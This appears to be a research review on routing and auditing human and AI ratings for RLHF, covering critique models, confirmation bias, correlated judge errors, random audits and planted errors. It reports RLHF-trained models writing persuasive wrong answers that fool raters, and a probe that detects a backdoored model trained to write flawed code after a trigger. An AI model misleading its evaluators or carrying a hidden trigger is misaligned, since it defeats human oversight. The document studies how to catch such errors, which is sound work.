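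Without such a filter, another crowdworker may add little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, when labelling texts, crowdworkers agreed with other human coders less than language models did. That study measured agreement rather than correctness, and the texts weren't AI outputs.

Review works better when the reviewer has an original to compare with. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may still be hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. An AI's answer to an open question often has no original to compare it with.

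### Critique models

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested critique models on summaries of long passages. People listed every flaw they could find in a summary, without help or with up to eight suggestions from a model. They found about 50% more flaws with the suggestions, in roughly the same time.

Reviewers might have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half. The writers judged valid 71% of the flaws reported with help and 73% of those reported without it, so the extra reports were nearly as sound as the others.

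A critique model's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists. Saunders and colleagues found that their models sometimes recognised a bad answer but could not explain what was wrong with it. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising bad answers and explaining their flaws did not clearly narrow.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to computer code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also checked that an existing critique model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

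CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on a typical program and could run the code. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

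The drawback is that a critique model which reports more problems also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total score:

$$\text{total score} = \text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more false alarms and trivial complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best labels for RLHF, because testing each one would have required a separate training run.

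The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a developer escalates 100 approvals, 40 of them wrong. With a critique model that raises few objections, reviewers catch 24 of the wrong approvals and overturn 6 correct ones. With a model that raises more, they catch 32 and overturn 21. The first model leaves 22 errors and the second leaves 29. But using the earlier figures of 100 for a false approval and 25 for a wrong rejection, the first model's errors total 1,750 and the second's total 1,325.

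People can filter out some of the false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were about as comprehensive as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs. They still contained more invented bugs than critiques written by people alone.

CriticGPT also found faults that routing only low-confidence judgements would probably miss. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. Whenever it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

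These two figures reflect more than the effect of assistance. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it also reflects CriticGPT's ability to select bad ones. Reading a criticism may also have made some reviewers harsher. The researchers didn't test whether training on the improved labels would produce a better model, and they warn that a critique model could introduce its own consistent biases, which RLHF might then reinforce.

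Reviewers can find critiques hard to judge. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three PhD students compared critiques and also compared the revised answers the critiques led to. Pairs of students agreed on 58.5% to 63% of the critiques but on 73.5% to 79.5% of the revised answers. A developer could therefore show the reviewer the original answer beside a corrected version and ask which is right.

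A shared critique can also make reviewers think alike. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish a pattern, but people could easily mistake closer agreement for greater reliability when it only reflects a shared list of complaints.

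### Whether reviewers should see the first verdict

Showing the reviewer the first verdict may save time, but it also suggests an answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who judged an AI's answers after being told that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions in both experiments.

In the first, 192 people answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned the AI and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's direct answer.

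Half the participants also read AI arguments for both options before questioning the AI. This did not significantly improve their performance overall, though they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. Their confidence reports were worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others. Help that makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes can therefore make their confidence reports less useful.

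In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, and the researchers asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, searched the web and then gave a final probability. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 for each right answer.

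Half the freelancers also received a GPT-4-written list of questions to research. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would usefully guide a non-expert.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was too small for a firm comparison and wasn't randomly assigned, so the study doesn't prove that hiding the AI's answer improves accuracy. It does show that long research can strengthen a mistaken belief.

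Recchia and colleagues tested AI answers rather than human ratings, so their results apply to routing only by analogy. A cautious developer would have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the rater's. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that reviewers benefited from quotations but not from the AI's verdict.

Reviewing blind has drawbacks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts. Hiding a model's labels from them made them take about 50% longer and slightly reduced agreement. A developer could limit these drawbacks by hiding the verdict only when it is an approval, since mistaken approvals do the most harm in RLHF.

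Reviewers may take too long to learn to discount bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested AI advisers that argued for false answers to science questions. After four consecutive errors, the unhelpful adviser still persuaded people 61% of the time.

A reviewer's confidence won't always reveal the problem either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They were also faster and more confident when the AI was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this result fits Koriat's finding on misleading questions and is not a general rule.

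AI reviewers are also sensitive to who gave the first verdict. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested language models by telling them that someone with a given level of expertise had endorsed an answer. On medical questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 35.6 percentage points when a board-certified physician had supposedly endorsed a wrong answer, but by 1.9 points when the endorser was a first-year student. Models also became more confident in errors attributed to high-ranking endorsers. A developer who sends ratings to an AI reviewer should therefore remove the rater's verdict and credentials from the request.

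### Verification tools

Verification tools compare an output with something outside it, so their results can contradict a rater and a reviewer who both find it convincing. Each kind of tool tests something narrower than whether the answer is good.

| Tool | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected result on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
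| Search engine | Whether published documents support or contradict a claim | Whether those documents are right, and claims that no document covers |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Whether the formal statement matches the question someone asked |

Tests are easy to run, but someone has to think of the right ones. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that passing a few simple tests is weak evidence that code is correct, especially if training rewarded the model for passing similar tests. A developer should therefore keep the tests used for review separate from any that determine the reward.

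Checking claims by search takes more judgement. As Huang and colleagues point out, checking claims only against the sources they cite misses claims with no citation. A cited source may also be disputed, outdated or selectively chosen. Huang and colleagues' AI checker reads the whole report for context and plans several searches. It then summarises the documents it finds, looks in them for details the summaries left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

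On their test set, this checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier tool that breaks answers into small facts and compares them with search results. AI agents helped revise the test set's labels, which may have favoured checkers that work in a similar way. Recchia and colleagues also tried a modified version of SAFE on their own questions, and it did no better than asking a language model directly.

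Some outputs have no outside check. No document yet records whether a forecast will come true, and the right advice often depends on what the recipient values. A developer can still check parts of such outputs, such as the facts in a piece of advice, but the rest needs human judgement.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Using a second AI model instead of an expert would probably be cheaper, but the second model may be wrong on the same items as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five AI judges on 5,003 human-labelled judgements. Two were Jev, the labelling model in the study by Ibrahim and Zaki, and Perplexity's Decider, which works in the same way. The other three were fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which can reason before answering.

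When Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. If a developer asked one of these language models to recheck 100 of Jev's most confident errors, the model would correct at most four on average.

Passing uncertain cases from Jev or the Decider to a language model did little for accuracy, and its main benefit was lower cost. Even when the researchers chose the threshold knowing the right answers, no such combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

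Some of these apparent errors may reflect different standards. On most of the sets with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Mistakes in the human labels could also make the judges seem to share errors. Even where the judges are applying a different standard rather than making errors, a second model that applies the same unusual standard won't bring labels for preference training closer to what people want.

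In the earlier example, Ben's 200 doubted ratings contained 120 errors. If an AI reviewer repeated 90% of them, it would correct only 12. Even if it never changed a correct rating, 188 of the 1,000 labels would still be wrong, compared with 90 after review by someone who errs 5% of the time. The AI reviewer's accuracy on other ratings doesn't affect this result.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and future events. They collected 25 answers from each model and combined them in five ways, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

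The models' stated confidence correlated with the level of agreement they predicted nearly as strongly as with their accuracy. Koriat found a similar pattern in people, who are most confident in the popular answer. Giving more weight to confident models can therefore reinforce a widely shared mistake.

Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain why models agree. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D, some pairs still chose the same letter more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. They suggest using predicted agreement to flag risky questions and send them to a search tool or a person. They tested only yes-or-no questions and models without tools, so an AI reviewer that can search or run code may do better.

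People and models may complement each other more than two models do. In the fallacy study by Nahar and colleagues, people and language models tended to miss different kinds of faulty argument. But the models stayed highly confident when they judged fallacious comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more confident about them than about sound ones. A person could therefore catch some fallacies that a model misses, but the model's confidence wouldn't show which comments need a person's review.

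That advantage may shrink as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged several messages with the AI were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. The researchers suspect that people did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer on the rest, which works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

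### Choosing a reviewer for two doubted ratings

McAleese and colleagues illustrate CriticGPT with a request for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path began with the folder's name. Suppose a rater tries one file inside the folder and one outside it, gets the right result both times, and approves the function with 60% confidence.

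A critique model is the best place to start, because the rater has a vague doubt and nothing specific to test. CriticGPT found that the check would also accept a folder with a similar name, or a link inside /safedir that points outside it. The reviewer can test the first possibility in a minute by creating a folder called /safedir-private and asking for a file in it. If the function opens the file, the approval is wrong, and the reviewer doesn't need an expert to confirm it. The same test would also have revealed a false claim by CriticGPT.

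The reviewer should also test the suggested repair. CriticGPT recommended a different way of comparing the paths, which would block the similarly named folder but not the misleading link, unless the program also works out where links lead. An expert is worth paying when nobody can turn the alleged flaw into a test, or when it is unclear whether the flaw matters.

Suppose an AI's report claims that a treatment works in older adults and cites a trial, and a rater is 60% sure the claim is correct. Another rater, who doesn't know the first verdict, could read the relevant passages from that trial and from later research. If the trial included nobody over 65, it doesn't support the claim. If later trials have conflicting results, a specialist should review the evidence for each side and decide.

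The table compares the costs if a wrong label costs 100, an expert 20, and a second rater with search results 5. In this example, search settles four claims in five, with a 5% error rate, and the second rater guesses on the rest. These numbers are invented, but the experts' error rates of 39% when judging from scratch and 9% when auditing evidence come from Huang and colleagues.

| What the developer does | Average cost of review | Chance of a wrong label | Expected total cost |
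|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps the rating | 0 | 40% | 40 |
| Asks an expert to judge from scratch | 20 | 39% | 59 |
| Asks a second rater with search results | 5 | 14% | 19 |
| Asks the second rater, then an expert if search doesn't settle it | 9 | 6% | 15 |

The expert who judges from scratch does badly here partly because Huang and colleagues used difficult claims, most of them false. On ordinary claims, an expert would probably make fewer mistakes. At these prices, an expert judging from scratch would cost less than keeping the rating only if their error rate were below 20%.

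## How can errors that nobody flagged be found?

To find outputs that raters confidently but wrongly approved, a developer has to select some outputs for review by a criterion other than rater doubt. The simplest way is to select them at random.

### Random audits of confident approvals

Suppose a share p of all confident approvals is wrong. If a developer draws n of them at random and checks each one carefully, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

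$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 300 approvals finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. One error would raise it to 1.6%, and three errors to 2.6%.

A bound of 1% still allows up to 1,000 false approvals in 100,000 approvals. The audit can also miss rare kinds of error. A flaw that affects one approval in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, and if raters approve that flaw, further training may make it common. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit as the model changes.

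The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they miss 40% of them, a clean audit of 300 gives a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%. That miss rate is plausible, since the experts who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues accepted between 24% and 49% of the planted errors when they judged claims from scratch. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as raters. Like other reviewers, auditors need something the raters lacked, and they shouldn't see the first verdict. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), AI labelled 19,405 publications, and a reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The results led the researchers to cut one of the AI's main counts to 42% of its original size.

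Much smaller audits can detect large problems. In the earlier example of two models with identical escalation figures, 12% of confident approvals were wrong for the better model and 29% for the more convincing one. Suppose the developer audits 50 confident approvals and sets an alarm to trigger at ten or more errors. The better model would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, and the more convincing one would fail to trigger it about 5% of the time.

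### Splitting a fixed budget

Every random audit uses a review that could have gone to a doubted rating. Ben, the invented rater from earlier, doubted 200 of his 1,000 ratings, and 120 of those were wrong. Of the 800 he was sure of, 80 were wrong. The table shows what 200 reviews by a perfect reviewer would achieve on average.

| Doubted ratings reviewed | Confident ratings audited | Errors corrected | Standard error of the estimated error rate among confident ratings |
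|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0 | 120 | No estimate |
| 180 | 20 | 110 | 6.7 points |
| 150 | 50 | 95 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 3.0 points |

Each review moved from low-confidence ratings to confident ones results in half a correction fewer on average, so a developer who wants clean labels should review only a small random sample of the confident ratings. One batch of 20 audits gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among confident ratings, but pooling ten batches would bring the standard error down to 2.1 percentage points, as long as the model didn't change much between batches.

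The best split is very different if the developer only wants to measure how many errors there are. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For Ben, that is 200 × 0.49 = 98 for the doubted ratings and 800 × 0.30 = 240 for the confident ones, so 71% of the reviews should go to the confident ratings.

The developer won't know these error rates beforehand, but a pilot audit can estimate them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) did this with an AI model that flagged LinkedIn records for a statistical analysis. A pilot of 350 audits found 62 records that the model should have flagged but hadn't, and eight that it had flagged wrongly. The missed records accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the analysis (uncertainty range 58% to 99%), so the method assigned the next audits to unflagged records. When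 the researchers added a rule about location to the model's labels, the pilot found only 28 missed records, their estimated share of the bias fell to 51%, and the next audits covered both flagged and unflagged records.

Some errors will go unflagged however good the flagging system is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the US food benefit programme and assumed that an AI could detect only certain types of error. When the AI flagged 60% of those errors, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that total to 25.

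*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the confidence threshold for review automatically. The developer sets a target α for the share of errors that escape review, which is one minus the capture rate. Auditors check every decision below the threshold and each decision above it with a small probability γ. When they find an error below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα, where η controls how fast it can move. When they find an error above the threshold, it rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

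With α at 20%, γ at 5% and η at 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.2 percentage points for each error found below it and rises by 15 points for each error found above it. These changes cancel out when auditors find 75 errors below the threshold for every one above. Auditors check a twentieth of the decisions above the threshold, so each error they find there represents 20, of which they miss 19. That means 19 of every 95 errors escape, which is the 20% target.

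The researchers prove that the expected share of errors escaping differs from α by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors}}$$

In the example, the share would be within five percentage points of the target after 2,400 errors. The proof holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or an adversary chooses them. Gibbs and colleagues developed the method for AI decisions, but the proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so raters' confidence reports would also qualify. However, if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, auditors must check about 80% of all ratings for only 20% of the errors to escape. The proof assumes that auditors correct every error they review.

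### How many expert reviews a cheap judge can save

An AI judge can review every approval cheaply, and its verdicts can make a small expert sample more informative. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as two-stage sampling, in which the AI rates everything and experts rate a random subsample.

Suppose the AI judge marks 5% of all approvals as wrong. In a random subsample, it marks 6% as wrong, while experts mark 11%. The AI therefore misses an estimated five percentage points, which raises the estimate for all approvals to 10%. This works even if the AI is a poor judge, though the estimate is then less precise, because the developer picks at random which approvals the experts see.

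Let n\* be the number of expert reviews that would give the desired precision without any AI, N the number of items the AI rates, and ρ the correlation between expert ratings and those predicted from the AI's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of expert reviews needed:

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

As the number of AI ratings (N) grows, the number of expert reviews needed (n) falls towards a minimum of n\*(1 − ρ²). In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, so 2,000 AI ratings reduce the expert reviews needed to 65, and adding more could never reduce them below 60. When ρ² is 0.1 and n\* is 100, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the expert reviews needed by only three.

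Searching for false approvals is probably closer to the second case. If 10% of approvals are wrong, and the AI judge objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, ρ² is only 0.29. A developer who wanted the precision of 300 expert reviews would still need at least 213 of them.

Kim also shows how to divide expert reviews between types of item. With 500 items of a type where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the cheapest design that matches 200 expert reviews assigns 33 reviews to the first type and 61 to the second. In the cases she examined, dividing reviews this way saved no more than 12.9% compared with sampling both types at the same rate. Her method treats expert ratings as the truth, so it can't reveal errors that the experts also make.

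### Planted errors

A developer can also add outputs with known errors to the raters' queue. This shows how often raters approve errors and how confident they are when they do, and nobody has to review the outputs afterwards. Suppose raters see 100 planted errors, reject 60, approve 15 with less than 75% confidence and approve 25 with more. The false approval rate is 40%, and sending approvals below 75% confidence to review would catch 15 of the 40 false approvals, or 37.5%. If a tenth of all approvals are wrong, experts would have to check about 400 randomly chosen approvals to find 40 false ones.

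The queue should contain planted correct outputs too, in roughly the usual proportion, or raters may learn to expect errors.

The main limit of planted errors is that they may not resemble the ones training produces. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* objects that test sets built by altering good answers don't represent the responses that a reward model scores during RLHF. A designer who reverses a cause or deletes a line of code hasn't, as training does, tried thousands of versions and kept the ones raters liked. Even real errors from an earlier model can lead the developer to underestimate how often raters will miss the trained model's errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a test using the original model's wrong programs would have put the false approval rate at about 30%, but raters approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs.

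One detector in the same experiment worked only on planted behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had built this probe from two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI. They subtracted the model's internal activity on one text from its activity on the other, and used the difference as a scale for scoring new outputs. On a model that Anthropic had trained to write flawed code after a trigger, the probe separated bad outputs from good ones with an area under the curve of 99.3%.

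Wen and colleagues replaced the simple scale with a small neural network and tried many settings, including different layers of the model. Even their best version did little better than chance on the model they had trained with ordinary RLHF. One possible reason is that a planted trigger switches the model between two distinct states, whereas a model that has learned to write persuasive answers may have no internal sign that an answer is wrong. They tested only one kind of probe on small models, so the result doesn't rule out better detectors. Still, success on planted faults is poor evidence that a probe will find the faults that matter here.

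A partial remedy is to plant the current model's own mistakes in the rating queue. The developer finds them by running full test suites or untimed reviews on a sample of new outputs. Many raters can judge the same wrong output, so each gold label can be reused. The planted set will still lack any error that the tests and reviewers missed.

### Signals from outside the rater

Disagreement between raters can help find errors without gold labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to estimate which raters to trust. The method alternates between inferring the true preference from all the raters' verdicts and scoring each rater against the inferred preference, giving more weight to those who often match it.

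Escalating only the cases where raters disagree misses errors that mislead all the raters alike. Suppose each rater approves 48% of wrong outputs, and the developer escalates whenever three raters disagree. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve a wrong output only 11% of the time. But suppose half of the wrong outputs are convincing and fool each rater 90% of the time, while the other half fool each rater 6% of the time. The average is still 48%, but all three raters approve 36% of the wrong outputs, and none of those cases triggers a review.

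Reliability scores can make this worse, because a rater who repeatedly catches an error that most others miss looks unreliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. At a weight of 1, training takes the label at face value. At 0.5 it ignores the label, and below 0.5 it treats the label as evidence for the opposite preference. If a developer derived these weights from agreement with the majority, training could treat a correct dissent as support for the error.

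A model of which items raters tend to misjudge avoids relying on the majority. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the preference formula used in RLHF for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values. In a setting where annotators were often unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. A simple way to picture such an adjustment is to multiply the gap between two scores by a reliability b:

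$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When two answers' scores differ by two points, a fully reliable rater (b = 1) picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a b of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. At b = 0, the choice carries no information and does not change the scores. A router could escalate items with a low estimated b, even when the rater is confident. The developer needs past ratings with gold labels to estimate b, and the estimate will lag when a model starts misleading raters in new ways.

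*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models what evaluators wrongly believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback. It also analyses when the feedback remains ambiguous even with such a model. In those cases the developer needs new evidence, because reinterpreting the existing ratings won't resolve the ambiguity.

The prompt often shows how high an output's stakes are. If 10% of confident approvals are wrong, a reviewer errs 5% of the time and a review costs 10, then review is worthwhile under the cost rule given earlier whenever a wrong label would cost more than 200. Stakes don't indicate whether a label is right, so this rule may find no more errors than a random audit, but the errors it finds matter more. For training data, the harm is harder to judge from one prompt, because the reward model may apply what it learns from a harmless question to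 a dangerous one.

Failed checks by tools are more specific signals. A failed test or a citation that leads nowhere is a reason to review a rating even when the rater was certain. If a tool crashes or finds nothing, the output should not count as having passed. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) combines several such checks on scientific data. It divides each check's score by that check's alarm level and takes the largest result. A result above 1 is flagged, and people review the highest values first. The researchers say this can reduce an impossible audit of ten thousand records to a feasible one of a few hundred. For ratings, a developer might combine rater disagreement, the predicted chance of a misjudgement and the share of failed tests.

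### Choosing checks when reviewers share a bias

If reviewers may share a bias, the developer must decide whether to pay for another opinion. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a planning problem. Their system starts with a label and can accept it, ask another judge whether it looks right ("inspect"), get a fresh label that replaces the old one if they differ ("relabel"), pay for a final ruling ("arbitrate"), or leave the case unresolved. It tracks the joint probability that the label is correct and that a bias is influencing the judges. It looks several steps ahead and picks the action with the lowest expected total of fees and penalties.

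In their model, a judge's log-odds of supporting a label are w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong. An active bias towards the label adds d. If d equals 2w, a biased judge supports a wrong label as often as an unbiased judge supports a right one. With w at 1, both do so 73% of the time, so no number of inspections can show whether the label is right or the judge is biased.

Suppose a wrong label is initially given a 70% chance of being right, and the bias a 25% chance of being active. After ten inspections, a method that treats each opinion as independent would typically give the wrong label a probability above 99%. Yang and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 100% as inspections continue, whenever d is greater than w. JABER's estimate instead settles at 87.5%, because it still allows for the possibility that the bias is active. JABER can then switch to relabelling or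 arbitration, which help if the bias affects them differently.

The researchers tested JABER on 40 factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using AI models for all the reviewers. They gave eight claims a wrong starting label. The models that inspected and relabelled claims also read a background note that could be misleading, while the arbitrating model searched for evidence without seeing the note. In one case, the note gave the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*. Inspection and relabelling both supported the wrong verdict, and JABER estimated a 76% chance that this verdict was right. It still sent the claim to arbitration, which restored the correct label.

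| Method | Wrong final labels out of 40 | Average fee per claim (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept every starting label | 8 | 0 |
| Treat opinions as independent | 1 | 0.58 |
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| Best fixed order of checks | 0 | 0.88 |
| Arbitrate every claim | 0 | 2.64 |

JABER matched universal arbitration at a third of the cost. But by the audit formula, no errors in 40 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%. JABER's difference from the method that treats opinions as independent could also be due to chance. The best fixed order, which used the same beliefs and could also stop early, did exactly as well as JABER. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's total loss was 19% higher than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately.

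In simulations where JABER's assumptions held, it lowered expected losses by 4.65% on average compared with that simpler version. The developer has to know which biases might be active, the direction of each one's effect and how strongly it affects each kind of check. JABER also assumes that biases stay constant while it examines a label. Moderate mistakes in these settings did little harm, raising losses by at most 4.2% in one set of tests.

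More importantly, the check must not share the bias that produced the error. On LLMBar, a set of difficult comparisons, later AI judges agreed with the first choice 68.5% of the time when it was wrong and 68.8% of the time when it was right. Their agreement therefore gave almost no information about whether the first choice was correct, and accepting the first label cost less than buying more opinions. Catching a convincing error probably requires a test suite or an independent search rather than another reader.

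### An experiment on the central question

None of these studies compares raters' confidence before and after RLHF as a way of choosing what to review. An experiment could do so by extending Wen and colleagues' design. It would use outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, and from a third version trained on correctness as a control. All three versions would need the full text of every question and passage, which the original question-answering model lacked.

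Raters would work under a time limit without knowing which version had produced each output. They would first give a verdict, then separately estimate the chance that it was right, from 50 to 100 percent. Their pay would reward honest estimates. Half of the raters might be specialists, to show whether expertise changes the result. Every output would have a gold label from exhaustive tests or untimed review.

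The researchers could then apply three escalation rules to the same approvals, selecting those with the lowest confidence, those with the highest stakes, or a random sample. Contest puzzles have no real stakes, so the tasks should include some that do, such as code that handles payments, and a separate panel should rate the possible harm before seeing any output. Doubtful items often take longer to review, so each rule must get the same amount of reviewer time or money. Expert reviewers would also need to judge the escalated outputs without seeing the gold labels, to show how many of the errors in them they would correct.

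The main result would be the share of false approvals that each rule catches. If the budget covers a fifth of the approvals and they all take equally long to review, random selection should catch about 20% of them. The confidence figures in this table are invented.

| Captured by confidence before RLHF | Captured by confidence after RLHF | Interpretation |
|---:|---:|---|
| 45% | 45% | Raters still doubt many of the errors that remain, so routing keeps its value. |
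| 45% | 25% | Training has removed most of the errors that raters doubted. |
| 25% | 25% | Confidence was a weak guide from the start, and RLHF isn't the reason. |

Escalating the judgements with the highest stakes might catch no more errors than escalating judgements at random, so the researchers should also report what share of the total harm comes from the errors each rule catches.

The experiment would need about 86 false approvals from each version to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 45% from 25%. Getting that many would take about 290 wrong programs from the model before RLHF and 180 from the model after it, at the false approval rates in the original programming task. If two-thirds of all programs are wrong and each takes ten minutes to rate, the raters would need about 120 hours for these two versions. Ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other, so doubling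 that would be prudent. The original study used 150 hours of human work, so the workload isn't prohibitive.

Planting some deliberate errors in the queue would show whether the rate at which review catches them predicts the rate at which it catches the model's own errors. The researchers could then train a new model on the labels corrected under each rule and test it with fresh raters and gold labels. That would show whether routing reduces convincing errors or, as the selection argument suggests, mainly removes the ones that raters already doubted.
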